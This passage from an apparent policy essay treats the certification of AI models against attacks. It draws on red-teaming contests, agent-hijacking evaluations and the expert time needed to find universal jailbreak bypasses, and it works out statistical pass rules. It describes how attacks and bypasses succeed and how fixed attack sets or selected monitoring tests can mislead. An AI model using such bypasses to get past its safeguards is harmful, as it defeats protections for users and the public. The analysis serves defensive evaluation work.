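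A competition can also measure the share of people who succeed. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 217 active participants and 11 challenges. About 98 per cent completed the introductory task, but only about 34 per cent solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. The extra layers greatly reduced each person's chance of success. But if ten people each had an independent 34 per cent chance, at least one would succeed 98 per cent of the time.

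### Tests by government institutes

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested repeated attempts to hijack an agent that used a Claude model from October 2024. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent with a single attempt to 80 per cent with 25 attempts at each task.

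If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the success rate after 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100 per cent. The tasks must therefore have differed in difficulty. For example, if four tasks had a success rate of 71 per cent and the fifth never worked, the average would be 57 per cent after one attempt and 80 per cent after 25. The repeated-attempt formula overstates the attacker's chances when it uses an average over easy and impossible targets. To predict the effect of repeated attempts, a tester should apply the formula to each target separately.

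Better preparation helped attackers more than persistence did. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases in one test environment. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this particular model, which succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in three other environments they were not designed for.

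The British institute, UK AISI, also measures how long its experts need to find a universal bypass, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The institute had found such a bypass in every system it had tested. In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, finding one took ten minutes for one system and over seven hours for another released six months later.

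That roughly 40-fold difference comes from only two measurements. If both systems were equally difficult and a bypass was equally likely to turn up in any minute of work, two single measurements would still differ by a factor of 42 or more about one time in 20. The case for a real improvement is stronger than this calculation implies, because a publicly known weakness was enough to bypass the first system, while the second required a new one. The size of the improvement is much less certain.

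The effort needed to jailbreak a model also varies with the type of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Certifying a model against one kind of misuse would therefore provide little evidence about its resistance to another.

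In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal bypass for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and nobody outside OpenAI had a figure for the updated ones.

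### What a certificate could state

A certificate about attacks could limit attackers' success within a fixed budget, set a minimum for the time experts need to find a first serious failure, or set a maximum for the time a developer takes to detect and repair one.

| Quantity | Example of a pass rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success within a budget | None of 59 separate attackers succeeds in 40 hours | Real attackers can share what they find |
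| Expert time to a first serious failure | No serious failure in 300 hours of expert work | The result depends heavily on who the experts are |
| Time to detect and repair | The developer notices all of 29 staged attacks within a day | One success may already have done the harm |

The tester can treat an attacker's whole campaign, run on a fixed budget, as one trial, which the system fails if any attempt succeeds. The binomial formula then works without assuming that all attempts have the same failure rate. If none of 59 independent 40-hour campaigns succeeds, the certifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of such campaigns would succeed.

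That test would take 2,360 hours of work and cost $472,000 at $200 an hour. Ruling out a success rate of 1 per cent would take 299 campaigns and about $2.4 million. Even a 5 per cent chance of success per campaign may be too high, because if 100 such attackers tried separately, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The attackers in the test must also be independent, because if all 59 trained at the same company, they may all overlook the same weakness.

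Expert time is easier to collect because one team can produce a result, but a single result is imprecise. If a bypass is equally likely to turn up at any moment and a team finds one after seven hours, the certifier can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the average time for such teams is at least 2.3 hours. If ten teams took an average of seven hours, the lower bound would be about 4.5 hours. A search that finds nothing also gives a bound. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a serious failure would show with the same confidence that the average is at least 100 hours.

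If finding a failure takes an average of 100 hours, an attacker with 40 hours has a 33 per cent chance of success. To hold that chance to 5 per cent, the average would have to be about 780 hours, and showing this would take about 2,340 hours of searching without a failure, almost the same amount of work as the 59 campaigns. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the average time to failure and the chance of success in 40 hours provide the same information. They differ if experts learn as they go, because one team that works for 2,340 hours may find a weakness that no team would find in 40. The certifier should choose the length of each search to match the attackers it is worried about.

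Time to repair matters because an attacker can use a weakness only until the developer repairs it. Suppose attackers find a new bypass once every 30 days on average, and the developer takes three days to detect and repair each one. At least one bypass would be open about 10 per cent of the time. If detection and repair took six hours instead, this would fall to under 1 per cent. Developers that run a model on their own servers can update it for all users at once, which gives them an advantage over carmakers and device companies.

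A certifier could test how quickly a developer notices attacks by staging some through ordinary accounts, either before release or during normal use. If the developer notices all of 29 independent attacks within a day, the certifier can be 95 per cent confident that the developer would miss that deadline for fewer than 10 per cent of similar attacks. Real attacks may be harder to notice than staged ones, especially if the attackers make few attempts.

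Fast repair is most useful when each failure does limited harm, as when an agent sends misleading emails. It is much less useful when one answer could give someone the missing step for a biological weapon, because the developer cannot take the answer back. It is also of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can keep a copy, which UK AISI points out the developer can no longer repair. In both cases, a certificate would have to rely on how hard it is for an adversary to succeed the first time.

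### The cleverer attacker

All these measures are open to a serious objection: they apply only to the attackers who took part. The rise from 11 to 81 per cent in CAISI's experiment shows how much the result can depend on those attackers. A certifier that had used only the existing attacks would have reported a fairly resistant system, and more trials would have made that conclusion more precise but no more accurate.

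In the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the selected attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A certifier that tested Opus only with those attacks would have recorded no failures. Yet participants who attacked Opus directly did succeed, and their attacks worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. A fixed collection of attacks can therefore be much too easy a test for a well-defended model. In a case study that UK AISI published in November 2026, the selection of attacks could also make tests of monitoring systems misleading.

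Attackers also get better tools. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated method that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. If software can do most of the searching, a certificate based on how many hours an expert needs to find a bypass may lose much of its meaning once that software is available.

One reply is that a certificate can be limited to the attackers tested, stating who they were, what they knew, which tools they had and how long they worked. It can also expire. Vehicle regulators already do part of this with three-year certificates and yearly reports. FDA recommends further security testing at regular intervals after release, such as once a year. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI describes AI security evaluations as "a continuously moving target" and recommends that testers keep adapting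 them.

Three years would probably be too long for a frontier model. Suppose the authority requires that finding a first serious failure take at least 100 expert hours on average, and in a test it takes 300. If better tools halve that time every four months, the system will fall below the requirement after about six months, and after a year the average will be about 38 hours. Nobody knows the true rate of decline, so the authority would also need to review the certificate whenever someone publishes a new bypass or the developer changes the safeguards.

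The authority can also build in a margin by giving the testers advantages that real attackers lack, such as a full description of the safeguards. FDA does this by assuming that the attacker controls the hospital network. If well-informed experts fail, less informed attackers of similar skill will probably fail too. How much extra skill this margin would cover is unknown and can't be calculated with a formula.

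A certificate that states its date and limits is accurate, but it may leave out the attackers who matter most. A test against individual experts with 40 hours each may be appropriate for ordinary fraud. It would not show that the model could resist a government laboratory with 100 specialists and a year to work, even if the authority had just renewed the certificate.
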